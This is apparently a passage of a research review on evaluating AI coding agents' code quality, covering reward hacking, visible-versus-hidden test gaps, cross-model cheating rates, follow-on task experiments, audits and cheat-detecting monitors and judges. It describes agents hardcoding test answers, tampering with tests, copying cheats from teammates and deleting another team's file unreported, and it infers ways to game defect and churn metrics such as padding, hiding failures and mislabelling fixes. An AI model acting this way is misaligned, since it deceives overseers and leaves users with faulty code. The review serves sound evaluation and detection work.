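Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated exercise gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, so each attempt at cheating becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

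The argument works well for faults that users can see. A page that won't load or an edit to the wrong file will annoy someone within minutes, and no benchmark covers everything that real users ask for. The argument is less convincing for Composer's excessive questions, because users who got a sensible-looking question may have had no complaint. Cursor noticed that problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

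The argument mostly fails for harms that surface months later. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. If a customer discovers a fault 90 days after the edit that introduced it, the user has long since accepted the edit and the model has received its reward. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could have released 432 versions by then. The company could record the late fault and link it to the original session, but the training data would come from a version that no longer exists. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that training on data from an older version is harder and carries a greater risk of over-optimising.

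They expect agents to work on longer tasks in future, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. This should expose some faults invisible in a single edit, but a few hours is still much less than three months.

Slow harms seem to occur in practice. He and colleagues found lasting complexity in projects that had adopted Cursor. That complexity may have nothing to do with live training, but a user's reaction within the hour would not reflect this kind of harm.

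Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by users. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. Overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked, appears in 43.4% of the reports and destructive actions in 17.2%. Faked metrics appear in 2.4% and tampering with tests in 1.2%. Either agents rarely fake metrics or tamper with tests in ordinary use, or users rarely notice when they do. The reports don't show which, because users can't report what they don't notice.

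### Tests that a model can pass without solving the problem

Model A's reward has weaknesses too. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen Team rewarded a model for passing tests on repairs taken from real projects, the model kept looking for shortcuts. It did so even though the team had removed later changes from the project histories, because those changes could contain the answer, and had turned off internet access where the task didn't need it.

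Most of these exploits didn't help the model pass the tests. In one set of training runs, the model passed in 60.0% of all attempts, but in only 47.3% of those in which it tampered with tests. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed, so a reward for passing tests would reinforce this behavior.

The team then added a monitor that reviewed everything the model did during an attempt, including its commands, network access and the files it opened. When the monitor found a suspicious pattern, training reduced the reward for that behaviour. A separate AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor didn't yet cover. The table gives average results on three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two rows.

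| | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model that took shortcuts scored almost eight percentage points higher than the other model on tests passed, but twenty points lower when attempts flagged by the monitor counted as failures. If the monitor's labels are right, a comparison of the two training objectives based on test results alone would have favored the wrong model.

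Those labels warrant some caution because the monitor that set the penalty also produced the final figures. The model may have learned to solve more problems honestly, to take shortcuts that the monitor didn't recognise, or both. The fall to 0.56% shows that the flagged behaviour almost disappeared, but other cheating may have continued. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

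A shortcut can also produce good code. If a model finds the maintainers' original repair and copies it, the code may show few defects and little churn for years, even though the model hasn't shown that it can repair anything itself. Those results would not carry over to a company's private project, where there is usually no finished repair to find.

Models have also exploited AI judges used in place of tests. When the Qwen Team rewarded web pages using judges that assessed the code and still images of the page, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score, much as Copilot had padded its completions with comments. This didn't happen with a judge that based its score on what happened when a program clicked and typed on the page.

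### Passing the visible tests and failing the rest

A more common failure involves no shortcut that a monitor could flag. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. The team kept back a second set that checked whether the same features worked together. In a database, for instance, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

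gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program searched for solutions. Larger tasks had larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Models with higher general ability had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

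In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because it scored lower on the visible tests.

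Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Usually the agents built each feature separately and failed to make the parts work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such a gap between visible and hidden results is better evidence of how far visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest but limited agent would have a gap too. Zhao and colleagues go too far when they argue that any gap reflects gaming because the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification. They acknowledge that the database failure wasn't deliberate.

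Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap for one database task from 35 to 9 points, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. The experiment didn't train any models. The agents revised their code against the visible tests within each task, so the gap shows how optimizing for a test score affects a single program. Training on such scores would optimize the model itself in the same way.

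The finding about separate features matters most to a company that measures later defects. These features look finished when the code arrives, and the faults appear only when a customer uses two of them together, perhaps after the 30- or 90-day window has closed.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the same test.

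| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The large differences show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company can't judge a model by its maker or by an earlier version. The rates don't show which training objectives cause cheating, because the models also differ in many other ways.

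In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. The task looked complete to the person who had asked for it, even though the deletion harmed the other team.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what they see teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had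 seen an empty record.

If models A and B share a repository and B copies a cheat that A left there, B's record will look worse because of A's behaviour. Rejecting a cheat may not prevent this, since Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

### How a model could improve each outcome measure

The observed cases involve rewards that arrive within minutes or hours. Defect rates, churn over several months and bug attribution take much longer to measure, so any account of how the same behaviours would affect them is partly inference.

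| Behaviour | What developers and researchers have observed | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting less | Composer asked questions instead of making risky edits | Fewer defects, rewrites and traced bugs per change |
| Failing silently | Programs passed visible tests but failed when features had to work together | Fewer defects found within the window |
| Padding | Copilot added comments, and Qwen's model wrote longer web code | Fewer defects per line and a lower share of lines rewritten |
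| Writing code people avoid touching | Not observed as a result of training | Less churn, and fewer bugs traced to the model |
| Leaving fixes to others | An agent left damage unreported in Gray Swan's test, but not to improve a defect record | Fewer recorded fixes, and blame that moves to later authors |

A model can lower its defect rate by choosing easy work. Suppose a model introduces defects in 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and receives 50 of each. Its defect rate is 6%. If it declines 40 of the hard tasks and leaves them for someone else, it introduces two defects in 60 tasks instead of six in 100, and its rate falls to 3.3%.

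A model could also make its defects harder to find. In the online shop, the delivery company's computer sometimes fails to respond. If the code then shows an error message, someone will soon report a bug. If it shows a standard delivery date instead, almost everyone will be satisfied until parcels arrive late, and even then customers may blame the delivery company. A reward based on recorded fixes would favour the code that hides the failure.

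Agents also have considerable control over how many fixes are recorded. If the agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied had stopped repairing their own work, and nobody else had repaired it during the month, the share of their pull requests with a verified fix would have fallen from 4.5% to about 1.4%, even though every defect was still there. No study has shown a model doing this on purpose, but a penalty for each recorded fix would encourage it.

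Churn is currently the most exposed of the three measures, because Cursor already trains and evaluates with early versions of it. Padding alone can produce the difference between A and B in the running example. If people rewrite 12 of a model's 100 lines, its churn is 12%. If the model also adds 50 lines of comments that nobody changes, its churn falls to 8%, because the 12 rewritten lines are now out of 150.

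A model might also lower its churn by putting its code in new files. If people change new files less because they are new, and not because of the kind of code in them, moving all of a model's code into new files would cut churn from 12% to about 7%, based on the hazard ratio of 0.57 that Rahman and colleagues found. The project would accumulate small files, some of them repeating what others already do. Tangled code would also lower churn if programmers preferred to work around it. Both possibilities are inferred, and developers of live-trained models could check for them by counting new files and duplicated code.

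An agent that maintains its own code can lower churn more directly by never revising its earlier lines. When a requirement changes, it can add a special case elsewhere and leave the old code as it is. Each addition makes the next change harder.

Bug attribution is harder to train on directly, since a traced bug may be years old, but a model could still look better on it by exploiting the weaknesses of SZZ. It could leave existing code alone, omit checks, or let its mistakes be attributed to someone else's later edits.

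Agents usually write their own commit messages, so an agent could keep its repairs off a keyword-based list of bug fixes by describing them as tidying. This is again an inference, but the agent would not need to change any code to do it.

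## Follow-on tasks: measuring later consequences in an experiment

A company can find out whether code is easy to build on by setting the later work itself instead of waiting months for it. For example, the online shop could give a third model, C, both versions of the code, one with A's special case and one with B's rewritten date function, and ask it to add the delivery date to text messages to customers in each. C would probably call the shared function, which still gives the wrong date in A's version.

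In a follow-on task, a second author, C, must build on code that model A or model B wrote for a first task. C and the second task are the same for both versions, so any difference in C's results beyond chance comes from the code that A and B wrote. Nobody has to trace a bug to its author, and the experiment can give both models exactly the same work, which random assignment in live use cannot.

### CodeThread

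Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used follow-on tasks to compare agents' code with human code. Their method, CodeThread, starts from an ordinary benchmark task, which consists of an old version of a project, a description of a bug or missing feature, and tests. It turns this into two tasks:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions concerned and keep their names and parameters.
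2. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and a coding agent writes them again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the original issue. The second condition ensures that the follow-on task remains to be done.
4. The agent tries to resolve the original issue twice, starting once from its own functions and once from the human originals.

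Patel and colleagues built 1,377 such tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models. The models didn't all pass step 3 on the same tasks, so the main comparison covers only the tasks that all four shared. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of tasks gives these totals for the 406 shared tasks:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Difference in points |
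|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 |

The largest drop on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks that often span several files. In four of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did at least as well on its own code. Some of these results are based on very few tasks. FeatBench, a set of feature requests, supplied only 16 of the shared tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is a difference of one task, and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is a difference of two.

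Each agent also had only one attempt from each starting point. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, two attempts on identical code will have different outcomes half the time, so a single difference is weak evidence about the code. Across all the tasks, including those that the models didn't share, 454 pairs of attempts had different outcomes, and in 64.3% of those pairs, only the attempt that started from the human code succeeded. Chance alone would have produced a roughly even split, so the average effect is probably real.

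Human code had one advantage that may be unrelated to its quality. Developers built the rest of the project around it, and maintainers could see that code when they wrote the tests for the original issue. Comparing A with B would avoid this problem, because neither model wrote the original code.

### What made the second task harder

Patel and colleagues then examined whether the complexity or length of the first code was associated with a win for the human version. They measured complexity by the number of separate paths through a function and by how deeply its conditions are nested, and they measured length in two ways. None of these measures had a significant association with the outcome, but the confidence intervals were wide. The odds ratio for the number of paths was 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61), so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

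The association was clearer for input validation and error handling. When the agent's functions differed from the human ones in these respects, the odds that the human version won a disagreement were 1.83 times as high (1.15 to 2.92). Suppose the shop has a function that finds the delivery zone for a postcode. The original raises an error if the postcode doesn't exist, while the agent's version returns an empty value. Both pass the existing tests, which include only real postcodes. If the follow-on task is to warn customers about invalid postcodes, a warning that depends on the error will never appear with the agent's version.

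A language model sorted these differences into categories. A person checked 50 cases and agreed with the model in 48 of them about whether the difference concerned input or errors. Repeating the analysis with another model's labels gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70.

This explains only part of the gap. Among 262 cases where only the human version succeeded and the agent's functions behaved or worked differently, an AI judge traced the failed test to that difference in 20.6%. In most of the others, the cause is unknown. The agent's second edit also tended to be longer when only the human version succeeded, but the extra length may be a symptom of trouble with the first code or part of a failed attempt.

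Step 3 is supposed to ensure that both versions behave alike, but these differences remained. CodeThread therefore measures both hidden faults in the first code and how hard that code is to extend. A company would want to know about both, but it can't use the success rate to tell them apart.

The first task also leaves the agent little freedom, because its description covers special cases and even lists the implementation steps. The agent would rarely face a choice like the one between A's special case and B's rewrite of the shared function, so CodeThread may miss much of the effect of good or bad design.

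### People as follow-on authors

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with people, after publishing their plan. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a small Java website for finding recipes. The first phase, which involved adding a feature, produced 39 solutions with AI help and 37 without. The study took place in late 2024 and early 2025, before autonomous coding agents were common, so the AI users mostly worked with assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor.

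In the second phase, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to add another feature without using AI. Forty people completed the task on code from AI users and 35 on code from the others.

| Outcome of the second phase | Code from AI users | Code from others | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
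| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI users' code to 38 minutes slower. The second phase had 75 participants, short of the 128 the team wanted, which was enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a moderate one. The trial is good evidence against large harm from that generation of tools, but it does not rule out smaller effects.

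In a second, Bayesian analysis, the final code was slightly better when its first developer was a habitual AI user, scoring 0.10 points higher (0.02 to 0.19) on the CodeHealth quality scale. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

Random assignment covered only the second developers. In the first phase, people who preferred AI used it, and they included more Java beginners. The Bayesian analysis adjusted for Java skill, but other differences between the first authors may remain. Dropout was also heavy, with only a third of the 225 people set aside for the second phase submitting a working solution. If awkward code made more people give up, the finishers' times would understate the harm, much as abandoned tasks distorted METR's experiment. If an AI does the follow-on task instead, the company can count every abandoned attempt as a failure.

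### What other benchmarks hold fixed

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) came close to the design needed to compare A and B. Its benchmark has more than 500 small Python problems. Various AI systems write the first programs, and one fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then adapts each program to a changed requirement, for example a new function or a different form of input. On one set of problems, the fixed model succeeded within five attempts in 35.5% of cases when it started from plain GPT-4o-mini code, and in 50.5% when it started from code by MaintainCoder, a team of agents that plans the program's structure first. The first programs also differed somewhat in how often they were correct, so structure may not explain the whole gap.

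The same experiment shows how measuring effort as a percentage can mislead. The fixed model changed slightly more lines in MaintainCoder's programs (19.0 on average) than in the plain ones (17.0). As a percentage of the original program, the change was 29% for MaintainCoder and 140% for the plain code, which suggests that MaintainCoder's programs were much longer. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage, but longer code lowers it, just as padding lowers churn. The number of lines changed is therefore the safer measure for A and B.

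In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have each model maintain a project for up to 20 rounds. Every task has a fixed starting version, a fixed target version that came on average 233 days later in the project's real history, and the target's tests. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes requirements, and a second agent, normally using the same model, changes the code. The original set had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later release with 226.

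The score is a weighted average over the rounds:

score = sum of (γ^*i* × *a*ᵢ) ÷ sum of γ^*i*,

where *a*ᵢ is the share of the missing tests that the code passes after round *i*, and becomes negative if the code passes fewer tests than at the start. With γ above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one model scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 1 the first model wins, by 0.60 to 0.57, but with γ = 2 the second wins, by 0.71 to 0.60.

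When the team raised γ, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose in the ranking while those from GPT, MiniMax and DeepSeek fell. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this reflects the providers' training strategies. That is possible, but the models also differ in many other ways. Two models also soon end up doing different work, because the requirements depend on the current code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives every model the same requirements. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and at each stage an agent extends its own earlier program. One problem starts with a search tool for Python code and later adds other languages, so an agent that has tied everything to Python must rewrite a lot of its code. The instructions specify what the program must do but not how to structure it, and the agent can't see the tests. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every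 test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, but it barely predicted whether the agent passed the next stage (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly predicted the next stage's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better. When the team told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Like CodeThread's results, these suggest that a standard measure of tidy code can't replace an attempt to extend the code.

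The table compares the five designs.

| Study | First code | Follow-on author | Follow-on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeThread | The agent's or the original human code | Same model for both versions | Same for both versions |
| Echoes of AI | From developers with or without AI | Developers assigned at random | Same for everyone |
| MaintainCoder | From different AI systems | One fixed model | Same for every system |
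| SWE-CI | The model's own changes to a real project | The model itself | Same target, but requirements vary with the code |
| SlopCodeBench | The model's own program | The model itself | Same for every model |

### Testing models A and B

When each model extends its own code, the result depends on both how easy that code is to extend and how well the model extends code. Suppose the success rates on a follow-on task are as follows.

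| Follow-on author | Starting from A's code | Starting from B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 76% |
| B | 54% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 56% |

When each model extends only its own code, A leads by 70% to 60%. But every follow-on author scores six points higher when starting from B's code. A is therefore better at extending code, while B writes code that is easier to extend. A would score higher on SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench, which is reasonable if the company plans to use a single model for everything. To compare the code itself, the company needs to have the same follow-on author extend both models' code.

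A suitable experiment has four steps:

1. A and B, trained from the same base model, attempt the same first tasks several times each, with the same tools, instructions and limits. The tasks specify what the software must do and leave its structure open.
2. Hidden tests show which attempts work.
3. C receives working versions without their authors' names and attempts the same follow-on task several times on each.
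4. The company compares C's success rate, cost and time, task by task.

C should be neither A nor B, because a model may find code in its own style easier to work with. Even a third model can favor one of them. For instance, if C's developers trained it mainly on tests, it may share some of A's habits. The company could use two or three follow-on authors with different training. If they differ in whose code they extend more easily, the result depends on the choice of author, and the company should choose one like the author it will actually use.

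Step 2 can introduce the same selection problem as a study of merged code. Suppose A produces working code for 80 of 100 tasks and B for 60. C then succeeds on 40 of A's versions (50%) and 36 of B's (60%). B's code may look easier to extend only because B failed the harder tasks. The company should compare C's results on tasks where both models produced working code, and separately report how many of the original 100 tasks succeeded at both steps (40 for A and 36 for B).

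The experiment needs many tasks. In CodeThread, the two starting points led to different outcomes in about 18% of comparisons. If the same were true of A and B, with one attempt each, the company would need about 560 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five points, and almost 1,600 for a gap of three. Repeated attempts reduce the noise within each task, but they can't replace a variety of tasks, because a hundred attempts to extend the date function would only show how A and B handled dates.

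### Why people might find different code easier

A human follow-on author might rank A and B differently than C would. Borg and colleagues found that 79% of AI users added comments to the code in the first phase, compared with 54% of the others. They suggest that such comments can help a language model with later changes but are of limited use to people. Code length may also affect the two differently, since a model can read a thousand extra lines in seconds, at some cost, while a person may need an afternoon. On the other hand, a developer who knows the business may notice that an empty delivery zone makes no sense, while a model might build on it.

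Patel and colleagues left out human follow-on authors because recruiting enough developers wasn't feasible. People also vary so much that small differences are hard to detect. In the trial by Borg and colleagues, one person reported finishing the second task in under 30 minutes and another took 13 hours. Nearly half of the 151 participants didn't work in one uninterrupted session, so the team often had to rely on participants' own estimates of the time they spent.

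A company could use C for most tasks and have people repeat a random sample of them. Each developer could extend A's code on some tasks and B's on others, so that differences in skill partly cancel out. If the results from people and from C favour the same model, the larger set of results from C becomes more credible. If they don't, even a large number of results from C is a poor guide for code that people will maintain.

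### What the experiment leaves out

Most of these experiments are short. CodeThread and *Echoes of AI* cover only two steps, so they can't show problems that build up over many changes. SWE-CI covers months of a project's history, but an agent works through it in at most 20 rounds, and nobody has to return to code they last saw a year ago.

The result also depends on the choice of follow-on task. A's special case does no harm if the second task has nothing to do with dates. If the company invents tasks that special cases make harder, B will do better because of how the tasks were chosen. Drawing the tasks at random from changes the project actually needed later would be fairer, since these would involve dates about as often as real work does.

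The experiment also has no live users, so a fault that affects only orders placed after midnight isn't counted unless C or a test encounters it. Most of these designs also use tests to decide whether the second task succeeded. C could pass them by adding another special case, which would count as a success while leaving the code harder to change. Recording how much work C's changes take and how large they are helps only a little, because a bad shortcut can be small and take little work. Experts could review a sample of C's solutions to see how often it takes such shortcuts.

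Developers could train a model on follow-on tasks by rewarding it whenever C succeeds in extending its code. This reward would be closer to what a company wants than a reward for kept edits, because it depends on someone using the code. But the model might learn what suits C in particular, such as long comments that people ignore. It might also learn to guess the usual second tasks and add features for them that most projects would never need. A high success rate with C would then be weak evidence that other authors could extend the code, so the company would have to keep some follow-on authors and tasks out of training.

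## Evaluation designs that are hard to optimise against

Follow-on tasks that developers keep out of training are one kind of held-out measure. A measure is held out only if developers also don't use it to choose between versions of a model, because choosing by a measure also optimises for it. If B's developers never reward low churn, but train 20 versions and release the one with the least churn, they have still optimised for churn.

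### Choosing a version

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats changing a model's weights through training, selecting among its outputs, and revising its instructions as three ways of optimising against the same score. Selecting the best of *n* outputs shifts a model's behaviour by at most log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, measured in KL divergence, or about 2 for *n* = 20. But even a small shift can reach a shortcut if the shortcut is close to what the model already does.

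The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several team members work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the result with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgment.

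A model can appear to have a lower defect rate only because its developers tried more versions. Suppose every version of models A and B has a true defect rate of 5%, and developers test each version on 1,000 changes. If A's developers try 20 versions and keep the one with the lowest measured rate, that rate will be about 3.7% on average. If B's developers try two, the lower rate will average about 4.6%, so A will look almost one percentage point better.

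Testing the chosen versions again on new changes removes this advantage but not lasting errors, such as low churn in code that only looks finished. The final comparison therefore needs a different measure as well as new data. Equal search effort, including effort on instructions and tools, gives further protection. Singh and colleagues also recommend limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and banning the withdrawal of scores.

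A held-out measure becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time developers see a held-out score and change something in response, they fit the model a little more closely to the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a way to reuse such data safely, based on differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much an answer reveals about any single record. A company comparing only two models can avoid the problem by looking at the held-out scores once.

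### Who keeps the evaluation

Developers who hold the final test can look at it more often than they admit, or train on it by accident. The usual remedy is for a separate group to keep the tasks, run the models and report the results.

Models are often trained on public tests by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in that benchmark. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the method that the programmers had changed and the condition they had added.

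Having an outsider hold the test can fail as well. Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked, yet it gave some of them private tests that others apparently didn't know about. A test also stops being secret once it is run on a model hosted on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt. Training on such prompts can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A company comparing A and B should therefore run both on servers that their developers can't read, or use each task only once.

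### Replacing used tests

Once a benchmark has leaked, or developers have tuned their models to it, it needs replacing, and the replacement may have faults of its own. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because tasks had leaked and partly because many of its tests were faulty. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

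On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

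Evaluators should audit a new test before relying on it. It also helps to run both the old and new tests on the same models, so that nobody mistakes a change of test for a change in model quality. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. The same is probably true of a fixed evaluation whose contents developers know. A company has an advantage here because its own future work supplies new tasks that neither model A nor model B can have seen.

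### Random deep audits

Recorded fixes leave out defects that nobody has noticed. In a deep audit, experienced people closely examine a sample of changes, whether or not anyone has complained about them. If the sample is random, neither the model nor its developers can predict which changes will be examined and make only those look good.

Suppose models A and B each make 1,000 changes, and users report defects in 30 of A's and 15 of B's. Auditors then read 200 of each model's remaining changes, chosen at random, and find defects in 4 of A's and 8 of B's. That suggests about 19 unreported defective changes among A's other 970, and 39 among B's other 985. The estimated totals are 49 for A and 54 for B, whereas user reports alone would have put B's defect rate at half of A's. The audit found too few defects to show that B is worse.

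METR published a good model for such an audit in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who had written each pull request. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and if they asked for changes, they said whether it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was too low in quality. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

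The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much their decisions vary even for code that was once good enough to merge. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated-test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

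METR cautions that the gap doesn't show a limit on what the agents can do, because they had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would. It also notes that the maintainers worked on old problems without the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human repairs. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and newer models might do better. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than the test scores, but considers this evidence weak.

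The baseline is uncertain. With 47 human pull requests, a rate of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%, which METR's error bars don't account for. This matters less for comparing A and B, since dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change their order. Disagreement among maintainers matters more, because maintainers who reject a third of accepted human work will also disagree about A's and B's changes. The company needs enough reviews for these disagreements to average out, and has to spread both models' changes evenly among the reviewers.

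An audit can also give misleading results if reviewers guess the author from the style of the code, or if a developer learns their criteria and trains on them. Reviewers miss faults too. For example, someone who reads a change for half an hour may overlook one that affects orders placed after midnight.

### Hidden tests, judges and records

Having people check all the code would be too expensive, so the company will want an automatic way to find code that games its tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared two such methods, hidden tests and an AI judge. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to a maximum of ten.

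The hidden tests added little to what the judge found. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. After reading them, the team classed seven as cheating and three as heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case. Three more heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, also passed the hidden tests. The best judges read only the problem and the final code, and made no errors on the clearly specified problems. On those same problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed nothing that the team knew of.

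These results rest on 12 true cases among 308 solutions. The team read mainly solutions that some method had flagged, so a cheat that no method flagged would not count as a miss. Gabor and colleagues warn that judges probably do worse on larger programs, and cite another study that found this.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found gaps of more than 40 points with hidden tests. The choice of hidden tests probably explains the difference. EvilGenie's were a random share of the same set as the visible ones, so faulty code that passed the visible tests could often pass the hidden ones too. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests combined features. A hidden test is therefore most useful when it covers something the visible tests don't.

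A judge also needs trustworthy evidence. If an agent can edit the log of its own work, a judge who reads that log may see only what the agent left there. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) had agents work in a sealed environment while a program outside it recorded every command and cryptographically signed the record, so that anyone could detect later changes. Each task had a visible test that contradicted the specification, so agents could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, always by adding a special case for the faulty test.

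| Method of detection | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| AI judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
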